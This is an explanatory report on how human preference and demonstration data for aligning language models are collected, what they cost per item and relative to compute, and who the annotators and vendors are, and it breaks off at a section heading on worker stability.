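# The cost, speed and quality of human preference and demonstration data for AI alignment

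## What are preference and demonstration data, and how are they gathered?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, begins as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a person asks. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When a user asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

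Developers close this gap with further training, and much of the data for it comes from people. The purpose is alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour that a person produces, such as a written answer or a recorded sequence of actions. A comparison is a person's judgement of which of two or more model outputs is better, and a set of comparisons is preference data. People paid to do this work are annotators, though companies also call them labelers or contractors.

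### One prompt in four forms

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model, such as "Explain in one sentence why ice floats." An annotator can respond to this prompt in four ways.

| Form | What the annotator sees | What the annotator produces |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt alone | "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it and floats." |
| Comparison | Answer A: "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid water." Answer B: "Ice floats because cold things rise." | A is better |
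| Rating | Answer A alone | 4 out of 5 |
| Rubric | Answer A and a checklist: gives lower density as the reason; mentions that water expands on freezing; keeps to one sentence; contains nothing false | Yes, no, yes, yes |

A rubric is a written checklist of what a good answer must contain, and either a person or another model can apply it.

An annotator who picks answer A over answer B has judged that A is better, not that it is good. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that models can learn from well-judged pairs even when all the answers are wrong. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is. A common five-point scale runs from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used an eight-point scale in 2022 that did not allow ties. Most of this detail goes unused, because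 almost everyone trains on which answer won and keeps the ratings only as supplementary information. Meta did use the strength of preference for Llama 2 in 2023, requiring a wider gap between the answers' scores where annotators felt strongly, but dropped this for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

### Training on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate demonstrations. Annotators write answers to a set of prompts, and the developer joins each prompt to its answer. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its parameters to make the token the annotator wrote more probable. Developers usually leave the prompt out of this calculation, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course based on the textbook, so the model learns to write answers rather than prompts.

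Training on demonstrations uses the same objective as pretraining, on far less text. According to Lambert, about 10,000 good human-written examples could produce a leading model shortly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers now use up to a million prompts or more, with other models writing most of the answers, and turn to people for tasks still new to models. Lambert's current examples are professional work in healthcare and law.

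### Training on comparisons

A model cannot imitate a comparison, so developers first turn comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, called its reward, and that the gap between two scores determines how often a judge will choose one output over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

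Suppose answer A has a score of 2.0 and answer B has a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and the sigmoid of 1.5 is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that annotators will choose A about 82% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score means little on its own.

To estimate the scores, a developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and trains this reward model on the comparisons. Training reduces a loss, which for each pair is −log P(winner preferred to loser). In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising choice shifts the scores much more than an expected one. Once trained, the reward model can score outputs that no person has read.

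Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses those scores to train the language model. The language model answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, Jurafsky and Martin warn, the model would typically lose what it had learned in pretraining, because the preference data is so much smaller than the pretraining data.

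Other forms of preference fine-tuning skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, defines an output's reward as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the probability that the model in training gives the output, divided by the probability that the starting model gave it. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two outputs' rewards, so the prompt term cancels and the developer can train the language model directly on preference pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to that of the rejected one. Jurafsky and Martin count two models that must run during DPO training, compared with four for the standard reinforcement learning method.

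### Why comparing is easier than writing

Jurafsky and Martin note that stating a preference requires an opinion about the end result but no knowledge of how to produce it. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves. Comparisons are therefore attractive where good writing is scarce or slow to produce, and where models already write better than the annotators.

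Choosing between answers is easier than writing one, but it may not be easier than rating them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators scored each answer alone and, at another time, chose between the two. The researchers found no evidence that choosing was easier or less ambiguous than scoring, and an annotator's preference matched exactly across the two formats in only 60% of cases. They had deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably lowered consistency in both formats, but the result weakens a common reason for favouring comparisons over ratings.

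### Why comparisons go stale

Preference data works best when the outputs being judged come from the model being trained or a closely related one, a limitation that demonstrations largely avoid. Researchers call this kind of preference data on-policy. Different models write differently, and a judgement between two answers that a model would almost never give has little bearing on the answers it does give.

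*CroCo* (2026) tested this directly by training one model, EuroLLM-9B, with DPO on the outputs of another, aya-3B, and keeping everything else the same. Gains over the baseline reached at most 1.7 points and often disappeared, whereas training on EuroLLM's own outputs had won in 10 of 14 settings. The effect appeared whichever model supplied the data, so the researchers reject the explanation that the gap came from weaker answers by aya-3B, the smaller model.

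The rule has exceptions early in training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) tested two rounds of preference fine-tuning, with every combination of a model's own outputs and outside ones. Llama-3 did better on its own outputs in both rounds, while Phi-2 did better on outside ones in both. Zephyr did better on its own outputs only after a first round on outside ones. The paper's explanation is that outside answers first teach a model preferences it lacks, after which its own answers become better training data.

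Developers can compare ready-made reward models on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests how accurately a reward model picks out the better answer. High accuracy is a good guide for selecting the best of several finished answers, but it is not enough to guarantee good results in RLHF. *RewardBench 2* advises developers to rebuild a top-scoring model's recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

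Developers can reuse a good set of written demonstrations for successive models, but they usually have to collect comparisons in rounds, with fresh outputs each time the model changes. Lambert gives two reasons for this difference. Developers train a base model directly on demonstrations, before there is any fine-tuned model whose outputs the data would need to match, and this training does not depend on a contrast between two outputs.

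### How OpenAI collected the data for InstructGPT

OpenAI described the data collection for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in unusual detail, though the example is now old. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells the resulting data). OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full time.

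Candidates had to pass a screening test. They flagged sensitive passages and ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because it could not legally hire by demographic group. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6 on the written answers, but treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgement.

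Researchers gave annotators written instructions to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, should not assume that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, annotators were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. The researchers kept revising the instructions as confusions came up and answered questions in a shared chat room.

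An annotator gave each output an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice. These questions resembled a rubric, but they were the same for every prompt. The annotator then ranked all the outputs from best to worst. The training sets had the following sizes.

| Training stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | Total | What annotators added |
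|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates the writing involved, because researchers made several training examples from some of the annotators' instructions. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens on annotators' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Ranking yields many comparisons per prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine, so the 33,207 prompts produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. To save money, they had only one person judge most of the comparisons.

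Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, 85% of the time. A second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group working under particular instructions, not to human values in general. Among the 19 annotators who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

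### Where the data comes from

Developers can have their own staff produce the data, as OpenAI did when its researchers labelled the screening material. This gives developers close control but seldom much data. For large quantities, they mostly buy from vendors, whose contracts often restrict what the buyer may later release.

Open crowd platforms let researchers post tasks for anyone who qualifies. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used one, CloudResearch Connect, to collect demonstrations for 1,000 instructions. Each worker received 15 instructions mixed with three screening questions in the same format, one of which asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry".

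Volunteers can provide data in languages for which a vendor may struggle to find writers. For the Aya project, about 3,000 fluent speakers of 65 languages wrote some 204,000 prompts and answers. The number of contributions in each language depended on volunteers' enthusiasm, though, and ranged from 14,597 in Malagasy to 79 in Kurdish.

People who use AI products also produce preference data, often as a side effect of using them. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to compare models.

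### The steps of a project

Whatever the source of the data, a project goes through specification, recruitment, a pilot, production, checking and training. The specification sets out what annotators should judge and in what format. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that it should also define the annotators' role, since that affects every later step. Annotators could extend the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or decide with some authority on behalf of the public. A team that wants annotators to extend its own judgement should recruit people who judge as it would, and OpenAI's screening fits that description. A team that wants them to decide for the public needs a random or representative sample of the population.

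In the pilot, annotators work through a small batch and the team finds out where the instructions fail. With a vendor, the pilot overlaps with production. A typical contract runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries, and Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches. The team checks the data by comparing annotators' work with answers the developer has already settled, or by measuring how often two annotators give the same judgement (the agreement rate). Coyne's distinction matters here too, because disagreement is an error if all the annotators are trying to reproduce one standard but is expected if they represent a divided public. The data that passes goes into training, and the team uses the results to decide what to ask for in the next batch. A team without a working training pipeline cannot give that feedback in time, and its data may lose its value before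 anyone uses it.

### Evaluation and disclosure

Developers also use the same kinds of judgement to test models. Human preference on unseen prompts was the main measure of success for InstructGPT. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models, sells comparison tests to companies. Lambert puts its annualised revenue at about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling them.

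Developers publish very little about how they collect preference and demonstration data. OpenAI released the full InstructGPT labeling instructions in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and that the largest recent public sets of human preferences are Nvidia's HelpSteer collections. Coyne finds that technical reports often explain choices about annotators only partly or not at all. Only the companies that train the latest models know what proportions of the preference data come from humans and from AI.

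## What does human data cost?

An annotator's hourly pay covers only part of what a developer spends on a piece of data. Five quantities determine the cost of an item that the developer can use:

cost per usable item = hourly rate × hours per item × annotators per item × (1 + overhead) / yield

Overhead is what the buyer pays on top of wages, such as recruitment, training, checking, platform fees and the vendor's profit. Yield is the share of paid-for data that passes quality checks. The table applies the formula to two invented cases, and every input is an assumption.

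| | General comparison | Expert item |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate | $30 | $150 |
| Time per item | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Annotators per item | 3 | 1 |
| Overhead | 40% | 40% |
| Yield | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per usable item | about $13 | about $131 |

For the general comparison, five minutes of an annotator's time at $30 an hour costs $2.50. Using three annotators raises that to $7.50, overhead raises it to $10.50, and discarding a fifth of the data raises the cost per usable item to $13.13. The expert earns five times as much per hour and spends six times as long, but works alone, so an expert item costs ten times as much. Ten thousand usable items would cost about $131,000 for the general comparison and $1.3 million for the expert work.

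Yield, the share of paid work that is usable, can affect cost as much as pay does. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked people and language models whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Annotators from an online crowd platform cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay all of them but used only the answers of those they retained. The yield was 44%, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. At that yield, the general comparison in the table would cost about $24.

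In the same study, whether students or the crowd cost less depended on the unit. Locally recruited students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, more than the crowd's nominal price but less than its effective price of $93.33. Per 100 correct answers, the crowd was cheaper, at $59.82 against $85.13. The crowd's figure must be based on its nominal price, because at the effective price 100 correct answers would cost at least $93.33. It therefore counts correct answers that the researchers threw away.

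### Published prices

Published prices range from eight cents an item to about $2,000. At the low end, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) hired annotators through Prolific, a British platform, for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people judge pairs of model answers for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) gives an older estimate for comparisons. For expensive work, Barber and Denain collected prices early in 2026 from 18 people at data start-ups and AI developers, and *AI 数据公司凶猛* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives quotes from industry insiders.

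| Item | Date | Price per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes-or-no questions about a short comment | 2026 | $0.08 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Comparison of two model answers | 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 | Liu and colleagues |
| Comparison of two summaries | 2023 | $0.67 | Lee and colleagues |
| Record of a user's behaviour in an app | 2026 | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) | 虎嗅网 |
| Recording of a work task with every step | 2026 | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) | 虎嗅网 |
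| Expert-built task with an automatic grader | 2026 | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |

Time explains much of the spread. Hakimi and colleagues published a full breakdown of their costs, so the formula can be checked against a real project. They paid six people £9, or about $12, an hour to read German TikTok comments with a median length of 14 words. Annotators said whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. All six judged the first 250 comments, three judged each of the next 950, and one judged each of the other 3,800. They made 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 to 12 seconds. Prolific's fee added a third to the wages, bringing the total to $416 for 5,000 comments, or about 8 cents per comment and 5 cents per judgement.

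The hypothetical general comparison costs nearly 160 times as much. Taking five minutes instead of 11 or 12 seconds accounts for a factor of 26, and the higher wage for a factor of 2.5. An annotator can't read two long chatbot answers and check their claims in 12 seconds. *Skywork-Reward-V2* required its annotators to use a search engine whenever a pair needed fact-checking, and to have code run before judging whether it worked. At $12 an hour, the price range of $0.10 to $0.70 would buy 30 seconds to three and a half minutes of an annotator's time, before any overhead.

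Lee and colleagues estimated their figure of $0.67 per example from Google Cloud's list price for human classification work, about $0.11 per 50 words, and the 304 words of an average example. They noted that this ignores the cost of training annotators and the difference in price between experts and a general crowd. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite the estimate as what Lee and colleagues paid.

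Raghavendra and colleagues compared the figure with a 2021 estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and concluded that a demonstration costs one to two times as much as a comparison. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because the two prices come from different tasks and years. It also depends heavily on how many people judge each pair. If an annotator paid $30 an hour takes 20 minutes to write an answer, with the same overhead and yield as before, the demonstration costs $17.50. That is four times the cost of a comparison with one judge but only a third more than a comparison with three.

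The most expensive row in the table covers reinforcement learning environments, which many vendors of demonstrations and comparisons also sell. An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping site, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. People who know the field write the tasks and design the grading, which may be a rubric that another model applies. According to Barber and Denain, a complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, though this is rare. The simulated setting is an extra cost. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000. Hundreds of tasks can share one such copy.

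Barber and Denain also found that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights. A vendor that can sell the same task to several developers can charge each of them less. The formula doesn't account for exclusivity because it estimates what an item costs to produce. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a $400,000 contract would buy 200 to 2,000 tasks.

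The Chinese prices are less reliable because they are quotes that insiders described to reporters, and there is no record of what buyers paid. Still, demonstrations now include recordings of complete work tasks priced at around $1,500, compared with the short written answers that cost a dollar or less in 2021.

### Hourly rates in December 2026

Annotators' pay varies almost as widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks listings on the platforms that recruit them, and on 4 December 2026 it included 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. Among roles open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour for mathematics and science, and the same for red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour). The table gives the highest and lowest platform medians for several kinds of work.

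| Kind of work | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance combined (open to US residents) | $300, Surge AI | $24, Volga Partners |
| Red-teaming and safety (open to US residents) | $150, AfterQuery | $50, Mercor |
| Medicine and nursing | $180, Handshake AI | $37, Invisible |
| Finance and accounting | $180, Surge AI | $18, Volga Partners |
| Law | $141, IXO | $20, RWS TrainAI Community |
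| Software and IT | $110, IXO | $30, Rise Data Labs |
| Work in English | $160, Alignerr | $12, OpenTrain AI |

For US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertises 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Differences between countries explain some of the wider gaps. When residents of other countries are included, advertised rates for law, medicine and finance range from $12 to $300. Differences in skill probably explain some of the rest, because such a broad category may include both specialist physicians and bookkeepers.

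These figures are rates offered on a job board, and the median counts each listing equally, regardless of how many hours of work it involves. Some offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

Advertised rates are also a poor guide to earnings, since platforms can cut pay or cancel a project after people have joined. As a partial check, the news site ForkLog reported that in 2025 about 20% of contractors at the vendor Labelbox earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120. Roughly four in five therefore earned no more than $90, which is now the median advertised rate for mathematics and science.

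The buyer pays well above the advertised rate. Mercor, one of the largest vendors, passes about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of financial documents that the news outlet The Information had seen. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. So if an annotator receives $100, Mercor's customer pays about $150, which is an overhead of 50% in the formula. This overhead does not include the time the customer's own researchers spend writing instructions and checking deliveries.

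An item that takes one annotator half an hour costs about $84 at the median rate of $90 an hour, assuming 50% overhead and an 80% yield. The same calculation gives $23 at Volga Partners' rate for law, medicine and finance, and $281 at Surge AI's rate. A developer can't tell from the rates alone whether the more expensive item is worth it, because a low-paid annotator may take longer or produce less usable work.

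### Does human data cost more than compute?

Developers also pay for compute, the use of the specialised chips that train and run models. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) estimates that developers spent about 3.1 times as much on human data as on training compute in 2024. If that is right, human data is the main expense in building a new model. Zhu and Kang expect human data to become the bottleneck for AI progress.

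They calculated the cost of data by adding up the estimated 2024 revenues of major data vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported costs of training leading models released that year, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. They counted only the final training run that produced each released model. They acknowledge in footnotes that this excludes the cost of building data centres and of earlier research.

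The two totals cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes data that developers bought for experiments, failed ideas and unreleased models, while the compute total leaves out the chips used for those activities. Sales to customers that train no leading model also inflate the data total, but it omits smaller vendors and developers' in-house annotators. The compute total also omits some models released in 2024. Without figures for each customer, nobody can say how far these errors cancel out.

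The mismatch between total data and final-run compute is easier to correct. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of a company's research and development compute spending that goes to final runs. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Applying these shares to the ratio of 3.1 gives the following results.

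| Compute counted | Human data as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 3.1 |
| All R&D compute, at MiniMax's share of 22.6% | 0.70 |
| All R&D compute, at Z.ai's share of 12.3% | 0.38 |
| All R&D compute, at OpenAI's share of 9.6% | 0.30 |

Using any of the three shares reverses the conclusion, and human data costs less than R&D compute. The calculation assumes that one company's share holds for all the developers in Zhu and Kang's total, and Denain and Wu warn that each estimate has wide error bars. However, human data would cost as much as R&D compute only if final runs made up about 32% of R&D compute spending, well above all three central estimates.

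Epoch AI, a research group, used company accounts to break down the spending of three developers. None of the breakdowns has a separate line for human data, but they give an upper bound on how much each developer could have spent on it.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
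| Compute for serving users | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Everything else, including staff | $2,900 million | $134 million | $120 million |

All three companies spent more on R&D compute than on everything other than compute combined. Non-compute spending includes salaries, marketing and rent as well as human data, so human data must have cost less than R&D compute. The Anthropic figures are the weakest evidence because they rely on press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to assume that the reported training cost was all compute.

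Zhu and Kang's narrower claim may still be true. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and reinforcement learning environments in 2025. That is twice what its final training runs cost in 2024. The comparison with final runs is appropriate for a company repeating a training recipe it already knows works. A frontier developer has to find the recipe first, and uses most of its compute to do so.

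Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The 88-fold figure is hard to accept as growth in the vendors' combined revenue. Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so growth at that rate would mean it earned only about $10 million in 2023, though it was already supplying annotators for InstructGPT in 2022. Zhu and Kang attribute the figure largely to Mercor, a start-up growing from almost nothing, which suggests that they averaged the companies' separate growth rates. They don't expect such rates to continue.

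### The assumed $100 per item

Zhu and Kang support their estimate with two models whose developers published both the compute cost and the amount of data. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 training examples and $500,000 of compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute. Both compute figures cover the reinforcement learning of an existing model and exclude its pretraining, which is far more expensive.

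Neither developer reported what its data cost. Zhu and Kang assumed $100 per example, which gives $14 million for MiniMax-M1 and $60,000 for SkyRL-SQL, or 28 and 167 times the cost of the compute. For MiniMax-M1, they say this assumes a person labelled each example, rather than the developer getting the answer from another model. The results therefore estimate what human labels would have cost and are not evidence that anyone paid for them.

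They add that data would still cost more than compute even if the price they used were ten times too high. That is correct, but published prices differ by much more than a factor of ten. The table shows the ratio of data cost to compute cost at three prices.

| Assumed cost per example | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| $0.67, as in Lee and colleagues' estimate | 0.19 | 1.1 |
| $13.13, the general comparison above | 3.7 | 22 |
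| $100, Zhu and Kang's assumption | 28 | 167 |

Data would cost as much as compute at $3.57 per example for MiniMax-M1 and $0.60 for SkyRL-SQL. An expert would surely charge more than that for a difficult mathematics or programming problem with a checked answer, so Zhu and Kang are probably right that human-made data of this kind costs more than compute. The assumed $100 is also close to the $131 for the hypothetical expert item.

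How much compute a developer spends on each example matters just as much. MiniMax's $3.57 is far below the estimate of about $2,400 of compute per task that Barber and Denain quote from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. At $2,400, compute costs more than nearly any task in Barber and Denain's price range, so they conclude that a cheap, badly made task can waste far more in compute than the buyer saved on the task.

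### What developers spend in total

Reports on individual developers mostly describe plans. OpenAI planned to spend $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* put the company's expected spending on training in 2025 at more than $9 billion, about nine times the planned spending on human data. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on all research and development in 2025, out of $34 billion in total, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which cites audited figures that the Financial Times obtained. The planned $1 billion would be about 5% of the research and development spending.

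OpenAI expects its spending on compute to grow faster than its spending on human data. The Decoder later reported that the company planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Training costs would grow about sevenfold in the two years to 2027, whereas OpenAI had planned an eightfold rise in spending on experts and environments over five years. These plans come from different dates, and OpenAI may have raised its data budget since.

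Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the year from September 2025. That would equal about a quarter of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training in 2025. Part of the budget would pay for software rather than human judgement, and it would exclude any spending on ordinary demonstrations and comparisons. Barber and Denain expect spending on compute to remain far larger.

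There is less evidence on what Chinese developers spend. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (November 2026), citing Forbes, puts the six largest developers' combined spending with US data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year. That figure excludes anything they buy from Chinese vendors.

The data vendor Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that, or nearly $560 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among Mercor's main customers, but the report does not break that sum down by customer.

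Growth has continued since then. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualised revenue at $34.6 million at the end of 2024, $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion in October 2026. Some of this growth may be business won from other vendors, so it doesn't measure growth in the whole market. Compute spending has also grown very fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, including the cost of serving its users. Mercor's annualised revenue from all its customers in October was less than a tenth of Anthropic's annualised compute spending.

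## Are there enough people to do the work?

Far more people want to work as annotators than developers can use, yet projects still run short of suitable people. "Availability" can mean the number of people willing to sign up, the number with the needed skill, or the number of skilled people who will work steady hours on one project. Difficult projects need people in the last group, but vendors tend to advertise the number of sign-ups.

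Mercor's network is far larger than the number of people working for it in a given week. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), put the network at more than five million experts. Josh Dzieza, who investigated the industry for The Verge and New York Magazine in March 2026, gives Mercor's own count of people working in a given week as about 30,000. That is roughly one in 167 of the network, although the two figures are eight months apart.

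The five million people Foody describes as getting paid can't all be earning regularly. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* that Mercor's annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June. If two thirds of that went to contractors, the share given in the previous section, Mercor was paying out about $3.7 million a day, or 73 cents for each of the five million.

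Even most of the 30,000 do not work full time. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Mercor claimed to pay an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day. Those figures imply about 163,000 hours of work a week, or five to six hours per contractor. About 4,100 people working 40 hours a week could do the same amount. The estimate depends on the $86 rate, which Mercor may have averaged over job offers instead of hours worked. If the average for hours worked were only $40, each contractor would have worked nearly 12 hours a week.

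A simple formula shows how a project can turn away thousands of people and still be short of labour:

hours available per week = applicants × share who qualify × share who accept × weekly hours each

Suppose a developer wants 400 hours a week from specialists in one branch of chemistry. If 10,000 people apply, 1% qualify, 60% of those accept and each works five hours a week, 60 specialists provide 300 hours, a quarter less than the developer wants. Persuading them to work seven hours each would close the gap without new recruits. The 1% is the acceptance rate that Sacra gives for micro1, a vendor that specialises in experts, and the other inputs are invented.

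### The vendors and the people they recruit

Mercor began in 2023 as a jobs platform that matched overseas engineers with technology companies. According to Dzieza, it changed course because so many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data. When Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive, some of Scale's other customers left, and Mercor was among the vendors that picked up their business. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025 and $20 billion in November 2026.

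Its main competitors include Surge AI, Turing, micro1 and Handshake. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* puts Surge's 2025 valuation at $25 billion and Turing's at $2.2 billion. Some vendors recruit under other names, so an annotator who works for Surge may know it only as DataAnnotation.

Vendors have changed whom they recruit and now look for people with experience in a particular occupation. For its early work on RLHF in 2022, Anthropic mainly hired Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's open crowd platform, and later added workers from Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic selected the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. More than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree, so education alone does not distinguish today's recruits from that group.

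According to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), by late 2025 Mercor was paying doctors and lawyers, and OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers and Juilliard music students. In September 2025, xAI cut more than 500 data labellers to favour specialists, and Scale cut a team of generalists the following month. Mercor's contractors also include cooks and osteopaths. Dzieza found an advertisement for experts in the humour of North American teenagers.

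Dzieza attributes the change to the weakness of chatbots trained on general judgements, which sounded clever but were too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception, because a computer can run code to check whether it works. AI developers began paying professionals in other fields to write rubrics that could provide a similar check.

General annotation work has continued alongside this expert market. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people doing small tasks through platforms such as Microworkers, Appen and ClickWorker, most of them with low pay and little security. The supply of people to label short videos is very different from the supply of tax lawyers.

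A poor job market helps to explain the number of sign-ups. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Handshake also runs a job board for people early in their careers, and Dzieza cites figures from August 2025 showing that postings there had fallen more than 16% in a year and that each one drew 26% more applications. Some of the people who have signed up for data work would presumably leave if ordinary hiring recovered, so the present surplus is a poor guide to how many would do this work in a stronger economy.

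### What workers say about stability

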